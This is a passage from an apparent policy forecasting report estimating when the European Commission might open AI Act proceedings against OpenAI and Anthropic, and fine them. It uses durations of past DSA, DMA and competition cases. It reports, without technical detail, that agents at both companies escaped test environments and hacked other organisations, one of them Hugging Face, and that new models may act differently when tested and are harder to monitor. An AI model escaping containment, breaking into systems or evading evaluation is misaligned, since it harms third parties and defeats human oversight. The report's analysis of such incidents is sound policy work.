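The conditions also have to match, because the result may depend on the model's instructions, tools and time limit, and on which other safeguards are running. The Hugging Face incident would be especially hard to repeat. Once the maker of the vulnerable software fixed the flaw, the model could no longer reach the internet the same way, so testers would have to rebuild the old software as well as the old model.

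Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. If those reports are right, a test that finds no problems will become weaker evidence that a model is safe.

The AI Office has some of the expertise it needs for this work. Pisonero Hernández reported that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That background suits cases about hacking. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who specialises in the safety and verification of AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. Abate's work includes model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

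The AI Office can also call on the scientific panel, whose members include specialists in evaluating models and in cyberattacks. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. This is a lot of expertise for a new regulator, though most of the members have other jobs, mainly in universities.

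There are still reasons to expect delays. Few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, according to Lawfare. The Next Web reported that before the AI Office gained its powers, it and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. A September New York Times investigation, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, found that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement.

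These problems make testing more likely to fall in the upper half of the earlier three-to-nine-month estimate than the lower half. But the Commission may not need tests at all. To fine a company for a poor risk assessment, officials have to show what the company did before the incident, and a model's behaviour a year later is weak evidence of that. Tests matter more if the Commission wants to require new safeguards.

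ChatGPT's designation under the DSA may prevent some duplicated work. According to the Future of Life Institute, the policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald argues that a company's AI Act documents can inform its DSA risk assessment, and recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their own assessments. This would help with OpenAI more than with Anthropic, but officials would also have another team to consult, so it is hard to say whether it would save time overall.

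### How many new models a case would span

In the roughly 16 weeks from late July to mid-November 2026, OpenAI produced two newer leading models and Anthropic one, not counting smaller or cheaper models. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2, which it announced on 9 November.

A 24-month case lasts about 104 weeks, six and a half times as long as this 16-week period. At the same pace, OpenAI would release 13 new versions during the case and Anthropic six or seven. The 16-week period is short and may be unusual, but even at half that pace OpenAI would release about six versions and Anthropic about three. The model that broke into Hugging Face was out of date before the Commission had opened proceedings.

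Platforms covered by the DSA change too, but a feed or an advertising archive usually keeps its basic design for years. Officials investigating TikTok could still open the app and see most of what they had suspected at the start.

### What a new model does to a case

When a company replaces a model, the old one becomes harder to examine. Testers need the original weights, and probably the instructions and safeguards that the company used with them. If the company keeps all of these, releasing a newer model does little harm to the evidence. The AI Office should therefore ask for them early, even if it hasn't decided whether to run tests.

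There can also be a dispute about whether a new version is legally a new model. The AI Accountability Lab ran into this problem with Luna and Sol. If Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI might not need a separate training summary for Sol unless the two differ significantly. A company could similarly argue that an earlier safety assessment already covered the newer version. Officials can avoid much of these disputes by building the case on the company's procedures, such as how it secures its test environments, because those usually apply to several models.

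An order to fix Sol would achieve little once most customers had moved to a newer model. A useful remedy would also have to cover future models, which makes it harder to write and check. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about three new versions in the six months that the Commission gave X to carry out its plan.

Releasing a replacement model doesn't protect a company from a fine for its earlier conduct, and delay may increase the maximum fine. The 3% limit applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, which in EU competition cases normally means the year before the decision. If a company's annual sales grew from €30 billion to €60 billion during a case, the limit would rise from €900 million to €1.8 billion.

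New models can also strengthen the Commission's case, because each should come with a new risk assessment. In its findings on scam advertisements, the Commission pointed to a weakness that had lasted through four annual reports from Meta. An AI company could show the same pattern across four releases within a year.

New model releases could slow a case if officials keep adding them to it. Each addition could mean another round of findings and replies, and by then there may be a newer model to consider. The Commission can limit this by fixing the period it is investigating, as it did with Temu. New releases might then add no time, but without a fixed period they could easily add four months.

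### Whether fast releases encourage settlement

Fast releases give both sides a reason to settle early. The Commission could get binding commitments that apply to the next model instead of a decision about one that few people still use. The company could end the uncertainty before the case reached its newer products. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to list their shares, according to an article summarised by the Future of Life Institute, and an open investigation would be awkward to explain to new investors.

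Still, even the TikTok Lite settlement took 105 days, almost enough time for OpenAI to release two new model versions at its recent pace. A company's promises would therefore have to describe procedures in general terms, and the AI Office would need staff to check at every release that the company kept them. A company might also prefer to fix the problem quietly and then argue that there was nothing left to settle.

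The Commission has its own reasons to hold out against a settlement. Settling might leave the dispute over the research exemption unresolved, and the Commission would then face the same argument in the next case. It could also make the Commission look weak. Voss has already said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, and Lawfare warned that vague promises in the first dialogues would lead companies to think the AI Office wanted to avoid confrontation.

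On balance, fast releases probably add five to ten percentage points to the chance that an early settlement ends the whole case. The reasons for settling apply mainly when the company can change something without giving up its main product. Better security around test environments may be such a change, but a limit on what a flagship model can do almost certainly isn't.

### The adjustments in months

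The table gives estimates of how each factor would change the time from opening to fine, compared with a DSA case about a similar breach. Every number is a judgement, and the ratings in the last column cover only the evidence for the direction of the change. The three to nine months for testing are already included in the earlier estimate of the procedure, so a forecaster should count them only once, and only if the testing happens after the opening.

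The midpoints add up to two and a half months of extra delay for a case without testing, and eight and a half months for a case with it. Neither total accounts for early settlement, which would end the case without a fine.

| Factor | Direction | Size in months (judgement) | Evidence for the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies, already in contact with officials | Faster | 0–2 | Weak: officials still lacked basic facts about the incidents |
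| First case on a new legal question | Slower | 0–3 | Weak: X received quick findings but a slow fine |
| Well-funded defence | No change | 0 | Moderate: the DSA data already include very large companies |
| Small staff, with more arriving in 2027 | Slower | 1–5 | Moderate: slow DSA hiring overlapped with a gap in findings |
| Companies' own disclosures | Faster | 2–4 | Moderate: checkable DSA allegations reached findings sooner |
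| Tests of the model | Slower | 3–9, if used | Weak: no AI Act case has yet tested this |
| New models added to the case | Slower | 0–4 | Weak: depends on how narrowly the Commission defines the case |
| Early settlement encouraged by new releases | Faster | 12 or more, if it ends the whole case | Weak: TikTok Lite is the only fast example |

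## Pressure from the United States and the timing of decisions

American pressure may have delayed the DSA fine for X by about four months. There is little sign that it has delayed preliminary findings or stopped a case. Pressure could similarly delay a fine in an AI case against an American company, and could also reduce the fine or lead to a settlement instead.

### Threats and decisions, April 2025 to December 2026

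Many of the American complaints concern a different EU law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets competition rules for the largest technology companies. *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* (Küsters, 2026) lists seven companies subject to the DMA, at least five of them American. The table therefore includes fines under the DMA and ordinary competition law as well as the main DSA steps.

| Date | American pressure | DSA steps | Other EU fines |
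|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | New tariffs on EU goods; trade talks begin | – | Apple and Meta (DMA) |
| May–Jun 2025 | Talks continue | Findings against TikTok and AliExpress; four pornography cases open | – |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | Threat of a 30% tariff; trade deal on 27 July; dispute over its wording | Findings against Temu | – |
| Sep–Oct 2025 | Threat of a trade investigation | Findings against Meta and TikTok | Google (competition law) |
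| Dec 2025 | Threats against European companies; visa bans | Fine for X; TikTok's commitments | – |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | Release of the X decision by a House committee; trade investigation of 16 economies | Grok, Shein and Snapchat cases open; findings against TikTok and four pornography sites | – |
| Apr–May 2026 | Talks with the Commission about the DMA | Findings against Meta; fine for Temu | – |
| Jun–Jul 2026 | Threat of a 100% tariff; announcement of an investigation into EU tech fines | Findings against Meta and TikTok; fine for AliExpress | Google (DMA) |
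| Sep–Oct 2026 | Support for X in court; steel tariffs tied to the DMA | Booking.com case opens | – |
| Nov–Dec 2026 | New tariff threats | Findings against TikTok, Temu and Meta; Meta's commitments | – |

President Trump set the first tariff at 20%, cut it to 10% for negotiations and then threatened 30% from 1 August 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk’s X amid US trade talks* (2025), which republished a Financial Times report. After the deal of 27 July, the US still wanted to keep open the possibility of concessions on the DSA, and this delayed the joint statement, according to Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025).

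The reaction to the X fine was stronger. Five days later the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that the trade deal had promised American tech companies fair treatment (Bloomberg, *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal*, 2025). Greer's office then threatened fees or restrictions on European services and named several companies, including the French developer Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the first DSA cases.

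Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report in July 2025 that called the DSA a threat to Americans' free speech. They published a second report in February 2026, shortly after releasing the X decision.

In July 2026, 25 American lawmakers asked Trump to open trade investigations (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Their letter named both the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The US government said the fine put the trade deal at risk (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, US trade representative says*). The next day Trump announced an investigation and predicted that the fines would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate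 EU trade practices*).

Politico reported, based on two anonymous sources, that by October the US had again warned it would not lower its steel tariffs unless the Commission softened its enforcement of the DMA (quoted in Penfrat, 2026).

The Commission has consistently defended its digital rules in public. In February 2025 Virkkunen said they were "the same rules for everybody", according to Fortune (2025). That summer an EU fact sheet on the trade deal said that changes to the rules "were not on the table", as Gizmodo reported. In April 2026, however, Greer said that the US was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). These talks don't necessarily mean the DMA will be weakened, but companies facing a fine might see them as a reason to wait.

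The timing of decisions can't show whether the threats worked, because there were so many threats that almost any decision would fall near one. Some threats also had nothing to do with the Commission's tech cases. *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) reported that the 100% tariff threat was aimed at countries that tax digital services, and the investigation of 16 economies was about excess industrial capacity (EY, 2026). A decision that was ready but not issued would be better evidence of the threats' effect.

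### Decisions the Commission reportedly held back

Journalists have reported at least three such delays. The shortest, which is also the best documented, lasted four days. According to Brandstätter and Hirst, Google heard on a Friday that the Commission would close its advertising case the following Monday, 1 September 2025, but the Commission suspended the decision hours before the announcement. They attributed the delay to Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner. Bloomberg's *Google’s Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) gave a similar account, citing anonymous sources. The Commission fined Google $3.5 billion on Friday, 5 September, and Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*).

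The Apple and Meta decisions of April 2025 are a similar case. According to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Engadget's *EU regulators reportedly delayed Apple and Meta penalty announcements*, the Commission had told at least one of the companies when to expect an announcement, then postponed it shortly before Šefčovič met American officials. AppleInsider reported that the EU denied delaying the decisions for fear of reprisals. The Commission fined both companies before the end of the month, so the delay was about two weeks at most.

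The X decision, the only one of the three under the DSA, was delayed much longer. In July 2025 three officials told the Financial Times that the Commission would not finish the case before the summer recess, as it had planned. They expected a decision once the trade talks were clearer, and one said "It's all tied up". The Commission replied that its enforcement was independent of the negotiations.

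The main rival explanation is that officials were being careful. Newman linked their caution to worries about getting the procedure right in the first major DSA case. The Irish Times (2025) reported in September that officials had spent more than a year strengthening the case for an expected appeal. Both explanations could be true, since officials who fear American retaliation also have more reason to make sure they win in court.

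The dates in the decision fit the officials' account fairly well. The European Commission needed X's answers about its new parent company, and X gave them on 20 June 2025, so a decision before the recess would have been tight but possible. X also submitted a new audit report on 1 September, but reading it would hardly have taken until December.

If the Commission had fined X on 31 July 2025, the case would have lasted 591 days instead of 718. The trade dispute can therefore explain about 127 days at most, if the officials were right about the original plan. It can't explain the first six months after X's reply, because the trade talks hadn't begun.

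The Financial Times pointed out that the DSA's lack of clear deadlines gives the Commission more political leeway than it has under the DMA. The AI Act has no deadline either, which makes a long delay possible. But the lack of a deadline doesn't make a long delay likely, since EU competition law set none for the Google decision, which was delayed by only four days.

All three reports concern fines. Delays in opening cases or issuing preliminary findings may have gone unreported, because companies and journalists rarely know when to expect these steps.

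There is also good evidence that enforcement continued. The Commission issued all three DSA fines, and every set of findings except those against X, after the trade talks began. It opened its Grok case 52 days after fining X and about a month after the visa bans. On 1 December, Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026) reported new tariff threats, and two days later the Commission sent Meta its findings on scam advertisements. The Centre for Future Generations saw the Apple and Meta fines as a sign that the Commission was willing to impose consequences.

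The EU also risked higher tariffs by delaying approval of the trade deal, which it was still debating in March 2026 (Bloomberg's *Europe Tests Trump's Short Fuse With Delays on US Trade Deal* (2026)). The longest gap in DSA findings, from July 2024 to May 2025, began almost four months before Trump won the presidential election, and it delayed findings against TikTok and AliExpress as well as Meta.

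### American and Chinese-owned companies

Six of the first 16 DSA proceedings concern Chinese companies, as Peers classifies them, and five concern American ones. The other five concern Booking.com and the four pornography sites. Trump's complaint that European digital taxes give "a complete pass" to China's largest tech companies would therefore be a poor description of the DSA.

X's fine came 718 days after its case opened, and those for Temu and AliExpress came after 716 days on average. If American pressure slowed cases, American companies should have waited longer than Chinese-owned ones, but these three fines show almost no difference.

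The last stage gives more reason to suspect a political delay. X was fined 511 days after the findings against it, compared with 304 days for Temu and 397 for AliExpress. Without the possible 127-day delay, X's wait would have been 384 days, between the other two. A political delay could explain the gap, but so could X's case being the first, or X fighting hard over access to the evidence.

Meta and TikTok are a better comparison because both run social networks and have received findings on similar subjects. The table shows the number of days from the opening of each case to its findings.

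| Subject of the findings | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' access to data | 542 | 613 |
| Addictive design | 785 | 718 |
| Protection of minors on the service | 713 | 886 |
| **Average** | **680** | **739** |

Meta received its findings about two months sooner than TikTok on average, the opposite of what we would expect if American pressure were delaying cases against American companies. Neither company had a final outcome on researchers' access by 6 November 2026, 378 days after the Commission sent both their findings on the same day. But Meta's first commitments took 944 days, while TikTok's took 655 in its main case. The commitments concerned different duties, so the gap may have had nothing to do with nationality.

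A deeper problem with the comparison is that the timing of one case can depend on another. The Commission often announces related decisions together. If it held back a decision on TikTok until it was ready to act against Meta, American pressure would slow both cases and the comparison would show no difference. The Commission might also hurry a Chinese case to show that it treats everyone alike, which would make the American cases look slow even if nobody had delayed them.

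There are also too few outcomes to separate the effect of nationality from other factors. Of the cases the Commission opened by October 2024, three involved American companies and four involved Chinese-owned ones. By 6 November, it had fined one American company and two Chinese-owned companies in those cases. A single fine for Meta would make the American share higher than the Chinese one. The cases differ in other ways too, since X is a social network whose breaches officials could mostly check by using the service, while Temu and AliExpress are marketplaces accused over illegal products. A fair test would need several American and Chinese companies with similar breaches, some investigated during a trade dispute and some outside one.

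### Why an AI case might face more delay

The first AI Act cases will probably look more like DMA cases than DSA cases, because the likely targets, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both American. Virkkunen's answer about equal treatment is easier to defend when the Commission is also investigating TikTok and Temu. The AI Office could investigate a Chinese developer too, but there is no sign that it is about to.

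The US also has an obvious target for retaliation in Mistral AI, which it has already threatened by name. Restrictions on Mistral's American business would hurt one of the few European companies that develop large models.

The Commission has its own reason to avoid a fight, because it wants the US to join a global AI pact. It hopes that a weaker Trump will make this easier, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. A large fine for OpenAI during those talks would be awkward. The Commission both negotiates on trade and enforces the law, and one professor says in The Parliament Magazine's *Blackmail or realpolitik?* that this invites conflicts of interest. It has both roles under the AI Act too.

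The US government could also support a company's appeal. It has said it will join the attempt to overturn X's fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. If EU officials expect it to do the same in an AI case, they may spend longer preparing the decision.

### Why American politics might now matter less

The Trump administration's position on AI has become less predictable. In September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he didn't mind "guardrails", according to Reuters, but later that month he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

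Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The US will find it harder to call an EU demand discriminatory if the company has promised something similar at home. The auditors' work could also give the AI Office useful evidence, if the office can obtain it.

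But the commitments could also slow a case. A company could ask the Commission to wait for the audits, and the US could argue that the problem is already being solved. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the American commitments were enough under European law.

When Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, Republicans will lose the committee majorities they used to publish reports against the DSA, so that source of pressure should weaken. Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the Commission, sees cooperation with Congress as an opening for talks on global AI rules but expects progress to be slow, according to Uuk. But the new majority can't easily stop Trump's tariffs, because he has been imposing them under an existing trade law and can veto Congress's bills.

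The next presidential election may matter more for the timing of a fine. If the Commission opened a case in mid-December 2026 and moved at the pace of the X case, it would issue a fine in early December 2028, a few weeks after the election. Officials with a decision almost ready might prefer to wait until the new president took office in late January 2029. A case that moved as quickly as Temu's would lead to a fine in July 2028, during the campaign.

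### How much to adjust the forecast

Forecasts for the opening of proceedings and for preliminary findings don't seem to need extra time. These steps harm a company much less than a fine does, and the Commission has kept taking them throughout the dispute with the United States.

A reasonable guess is that US pressure has a one-in-three chance of delaying a fine by three to six months, and otherwise delays it very little. That adds about one and a half months on average. A forecast based on the X case should not add the full amount, because the 718 days that case took may already include a political delay. For a forecast based on all three fines, adding about one month is enough.

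US pressure may affect the size of fines more than the timing of decisions. In September 2025 The Irish Times reported that officials expected to fine X several hundred million euros, but the fine three months later was €120 million. Brandstätter and Hirst also cite a November 2024 fine on Meta as an example of political interference, saying that the competition commissioner at the time set it low. Neither case proves that US pressure reduced the fine, and the early estimate for X may simply have been wrong.

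A settlement would be the easiest way to avoid a confrontation. The Commission could make some of the companies' American safety promises binding in Europe, and both governments could claim success. This adds perhaps five percentage points to the chance that an AI case ends in commitments. The increase is small because the AI Office would still have to show that the promises reduced a systemic risk, and a company confident of American support might refuse to settle.

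## A worked forecast for the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

There is about a 60% chance that the European Commission will open AI Act proceedings against OpenAI by the end of January 2027, and about a 25% chance that it will fine the company by the end of 2029. The figures for Anthropic are slightly lower. If there is a fine, it will most likely come in 2029.

### The inquiries so far

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, on 31 July, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before announcing them publicly. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

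The Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine two days later, and on 24 August the AI Office sent its first information requests. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

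On 14 October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Later reports date the requests about the incidents to October, but some of the questions may be older, because Constantin (2026) wrote in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the first requests had already covered the security of test environments. In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail.

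On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc reported that it had not opened proceedings as of 6 December.

An opening on 15 December would come 113 days after the first requests, between X's 67 days and Temu's 125. The Commission opened DSA cases on 18 December 2023 and 17 December 2024, so the time of year is no obstacle. But reported plans are often delayed. Officials had expected to finish the X case before the summer of 2025, but the fine came in December.

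Reasonable probabilities that the AI Office opens proceedings against OpenAI are 35% by the end of December, 60% by the end of January, 75% by the end of March and 85% by the end of 2027. The DSA base rate is much lower, since only nine of 23 services faced proceedings within a year of their first request. But for most of those services, the press had not reported that officials were preparing a case.

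### Whether the research exemption covers the incidents

Two passages in the AI Act help the companies. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by Technology's Legal Edge, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The companies might therefore have no duties under the Act for an unreleased model.

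Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He also thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

The Commission has given two different answers about testing. In September it told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including the two companies' testing, might count as placing it on the market. In October an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applied once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Officials compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a lab.

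If internal use counts, the company already had duties before the incident, and officials can ask whether it properly assessed the risk of an escape. If the duties begin only with the escape, officials would struggle to blame the company for a poor assessment made earlier, but they could still examine how it reported the incident and what it did next. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which fits the September answer better.

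Some legal research supports the Commission. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act covers a general-purpose model once a company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even if only its own staff use it. The exemption for scientific research, in Article 2(6), arguably applies only to models that a company trains and uses solely for such research. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also sees a case for covering internal deployment, and suggests that the Act might apply when staff in the EU use the output of a system running abroad.

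This argument is strongest if employees were already using the same models for ordinary work, and much weaker if the models existed only in a test.

The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape may not count as a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible. He said that judging each incident separately was "not enough for legal certainty", and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad.

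The Commission may be able to avoid much of the dispute. MLex described the OpenAI models as unreleased, but The Next Web reported that one of them was Sol, OpenAI's flagship by August. If OpenAI was already selling Sol at the time of the incident, the exemption would be much harder to use. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

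On the wording alone, the companies have the better argument about a model that existed only in a test, and the Commission about one already on sale or in everyday internal use.

The dates could cause a second dispute. The companies disclosed the incidents in July, before the Commission had the power to impose fines, although their duties had applied since August 2025. A company could argue that a fine for conduct before 2 August 2026 would be retroactive. The Commission could rely instead on a breach that continued after that date, or on a later incident. MLex reported that another incident, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website, emerged around the start of September.

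The exemption is more likely to affect whether there is a fine than when it comes. It could delay the opening by a few weeks while lawyers choose between the two theories. The allowance of up to three months for a new legal question already covers any later delay. There is about a 25% chance that the exemption or another legal obstacle prevents a fine.

### Turning DSA durations into dates

If the Commission opens a case on 15 December 2026, the first preliminary findings would come on 20 March 2028, based on the DSA median of 461 days, which counts the four pornography sites as one case. A fine would follow on 11 July 2028 at Temu's pace, on 2 December 2028 at X's and on 21 April 2029 at AliExpress's.

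The adjustments for findings roughly cancel out if officials can rely on documents. The AI Office's small staff should delay findings by about as much as the companies' disclosures and earlier contact with officials speed them up. Testing a model would add about six months. The Commission has so far only asked questions, so any tests would probably happen after the case opens and count towards its length.

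A fine needs more time. Differences in evidence, staffing and new model releases add about two and a half months, and American pressure adds about one. The total added time is about three and a half months without tests, or nine and a half with them.

| Step and pace | Days | DSA pace | Documents only | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First findings, as fast as X | 207 | Jul 2027 | Jul 2027 | Jan 2028 |
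| First findings, DSA median | 461 | Mar 2028 | Mar 2028 | Sep 2028 |
| Fine, as fast as Temu | 574 | Jul 2028 | Oct 2028 | Apr 2029 |
| Fine, as fast as X | 718 | Dec 2028 | Mar 2029 | Sep 2029 |
| Fine, as fast as AliExpress | 858 | Apr 2029 | Aug 2029 | Feb 2030 |

If the case opens in January instead, every date moves back by a month.

The dates for a fine are based only on cases that ended in a fine, so a forecast also has to allow for slower cases, a settlement, a closed case or no case at all.

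### The probabilities

The chance of a fine for OpenAI by the end of 2029 depends on four estimates:

- There is an 80% chance that the Commission opens a case by the middle of 2027, early enough for a fine to be realistic.
- About 45% of such cases would end in a fine by then at the adjusted DSA pace. An opening in mid-January leaves 1,080 days. Taking off three and a half months leaves about 970 days, by which roughly half of DSA cases might have led to a fine. If tests take up another six months, about 790 days remain and the share falls to around 37%. The 45% assumes a one-in-three chance of tests.
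- There is a 75% chance that no legal obstacle prevents the fine.
- Extra settlements would replace about one fine in eight, because fast model releases and American politics both make settling more attractive. That leaves 87.5%.

Multiplying them gives

$$0.80\times0.45\times0.75\times0.875\approx0.24$$

Adding about one percentage point for a fine over withheld information brings the total to 25%. The DSA record supports only the second estimate, and even that one relies on a guess for the share at day 970, because the curve ends at day 858.

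The table applies the same reasoning to the other outcomes. All the figures are for OpenAI under the AI Act.

| Outcome | End of Jan 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | Range for end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of proceedings | 60% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 75–97% |
| Preliminary findings | under 1% | 15% | 50% | 65% | 70% | 45–80% |
| Commitments that end the whole case | under 1% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 15% | 5–25% |
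| Fine | under 1% | 1% | 7% | 25% | 35% | 12–42% |
| Closure without commitments or a fine | under 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 3–20% |

The range for a fine, 12% to 42%, comes from lowering or raising all four estimates at once. The low end is the product of 70%, 35%, 60% and 85%, and the high end is the product of 90%, 55%, 90% and 95%. The other ranges are judgements.

The probability of findings reaches 50% only at the end of 2028, nine months after the March 2028 date for a typical case. The March date assumes that the case opens in December 2026 and needs no tests, while the probabilities in the table include the chance that it opens late, needs tests or never opens.

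Commitments have fully resolved only one of the first 16 DSA proceedings. The chance in the table is higher than that because of the extra pressure to settle. Commitments that settle only part of a case are more likely than the full settlements in the table, but they wouldn't rule out a fine, as AliExpress found.

No DSA case has closed without commitments or a fine. The estimate for such a closure is still well above zero, mainly because the exemption gives the Commission a defensible reason to drop a case. The Commission could also close a case after deciding the company had fixed the problem.

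There is about a 43% chance that a case will be open with no complete outcome at the end of 2029, which is more likely than a fine. Anyone who expects the matter to be over by then is probably too optimistic.

For Anthropic, a fair estimate is a 55% chance that a case opens by the end of January 2027 and a 20% chance of a fine by the end of 2029. The unnamed official cited the Hugging Face incident as one that affected the EU market, but said nothing similar about Anthropic's. According to Stanciuc, the Commission has been asking whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. If none of the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached was in the EU, the case against Anthropic would be harder to make.

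The two cases would depend on many of the same legal arguments, so their outcomes should be closely linked. The chance that the Commission fines at least one company by the end of 2029 is about 28%, compared with 40% if the cases were independent.

Neither case appears to have a public prediction market. The nearest thing to a published forecast is Bloomberg's report, which covers only the opening.

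### What other kinds of case suggest

Several European cases outside the DSA could also serve as reference classes. The table shows when a fine would come if a case opened on 15 December 2026 and moved at the pace of each of them, with no adjustments.

| Case | From start to fine | Date of a similar AI fine |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Meta, Digital Markets Act (DMA) | 13 months | Jan 2028 |
| ChatGPT, Italian data-protection law | 21 months | Sep 2028 |
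| Three DSA fines | 19–28 months | Jul 2028 – Apr 2029 |
| Google, DMA | about 28 months | Apr 2029 |
| Meta, EU competition law | 41 months | May 2030 |
| Google advertising, EU competition law | 50 months | Early 2031 |

The Commission opened its first DMA investigations, into Apple, Meta and Google, on 25 March 2024. It fined Apple and Meta 394 days later but did not fine Google until July 2026, despite the DMA's 12-month target for such decisions. The DMA's rules are mostly specific bans and requirements. An AI case about whether a company managed a risk well enough has neither such a target nor such specific rules.

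Competition cases take longer partly because officials have to define a market and show how the company's conduct affected it. The Commission opened advertising cases against Meta and Google in June 2021, then fined Meta in November 2024 and Google in September 2025. An AI case wouldn't need that economic analysis, but it could involve equally difficult technical evidence. These cases are a good reason to put substantial probability on 2030 and later.

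Italy's case is the closest in subject because it concerned OpenAI. In March 2023 the country's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. It announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and later annulled it. The timing fits the DSA cases well, but a national regulator was enforcing a different law, and the case began with an emergency order.

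On 12 March 2026, Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled another data-protection fine, Amazon's €746 million penalty, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The court agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator hadn't assessed intent or negligence or considered the full range of other measures. It sent the case back to the regulator.

That ruling is relevant because Article 101 of the AI Act also requires intent or negligence for a fine. When a model leaves a test without being told to, negligence is the obvious argument, and the Commission would have to show what the company should have foreseen. A careful Commission would spend time on this before fining anyone. The forecast counts a fine on the day the Commission imposes it, so a later annulment wouldn't change the result.

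The DSA-based dates fall between those implied by the first DMA fines and those implied by the competition cases. That seems about right for a law that sets no deadline and requires no market analysis. The comparison gives no strong reason to move the central estimate, but it supports the wide range.

### Events that should change the forecast

The next table shows how much various events should change the chance that the Commission fines OpenAI by the end of 2029. Once a case opens, the starting point rises from 25% to 30%. The figures show the effect of each event on its own, so a forecaster shouldn't add them together.

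| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proceedings open by the end of January 2027 | 25% | 30% |
| No proceedings by the end of March 2027 | 25% | 8% |
| The AI Office decides to test a model after an opening | 30% | 25% |
| A new incident involves a model already on sale in the EU | 30% | 36% |
| OpenAI offers commitments covering the whole case | 30% | 12% |
| The Commission sends preliminary findings by the end of 2027 | 30% | 55% |
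| No preliminary findings by the end of 2028 | 30% | 5% |
| EU judges cancel X's fine over access to evidence | 30% | 22% |
| The US threatens tariffs specifically over the AI Act | 30% | 28% |

An opening in January should change the forecast only slightly, because the estimate already assumes one is likely. Silence until the end of March would matter more, because it would suggest that Bloomberg's sources were wrong about the plan or that the Commission had found a serious legal problem. The chance of an opening by the end of 2027 would then fall from 85% to about 40%.

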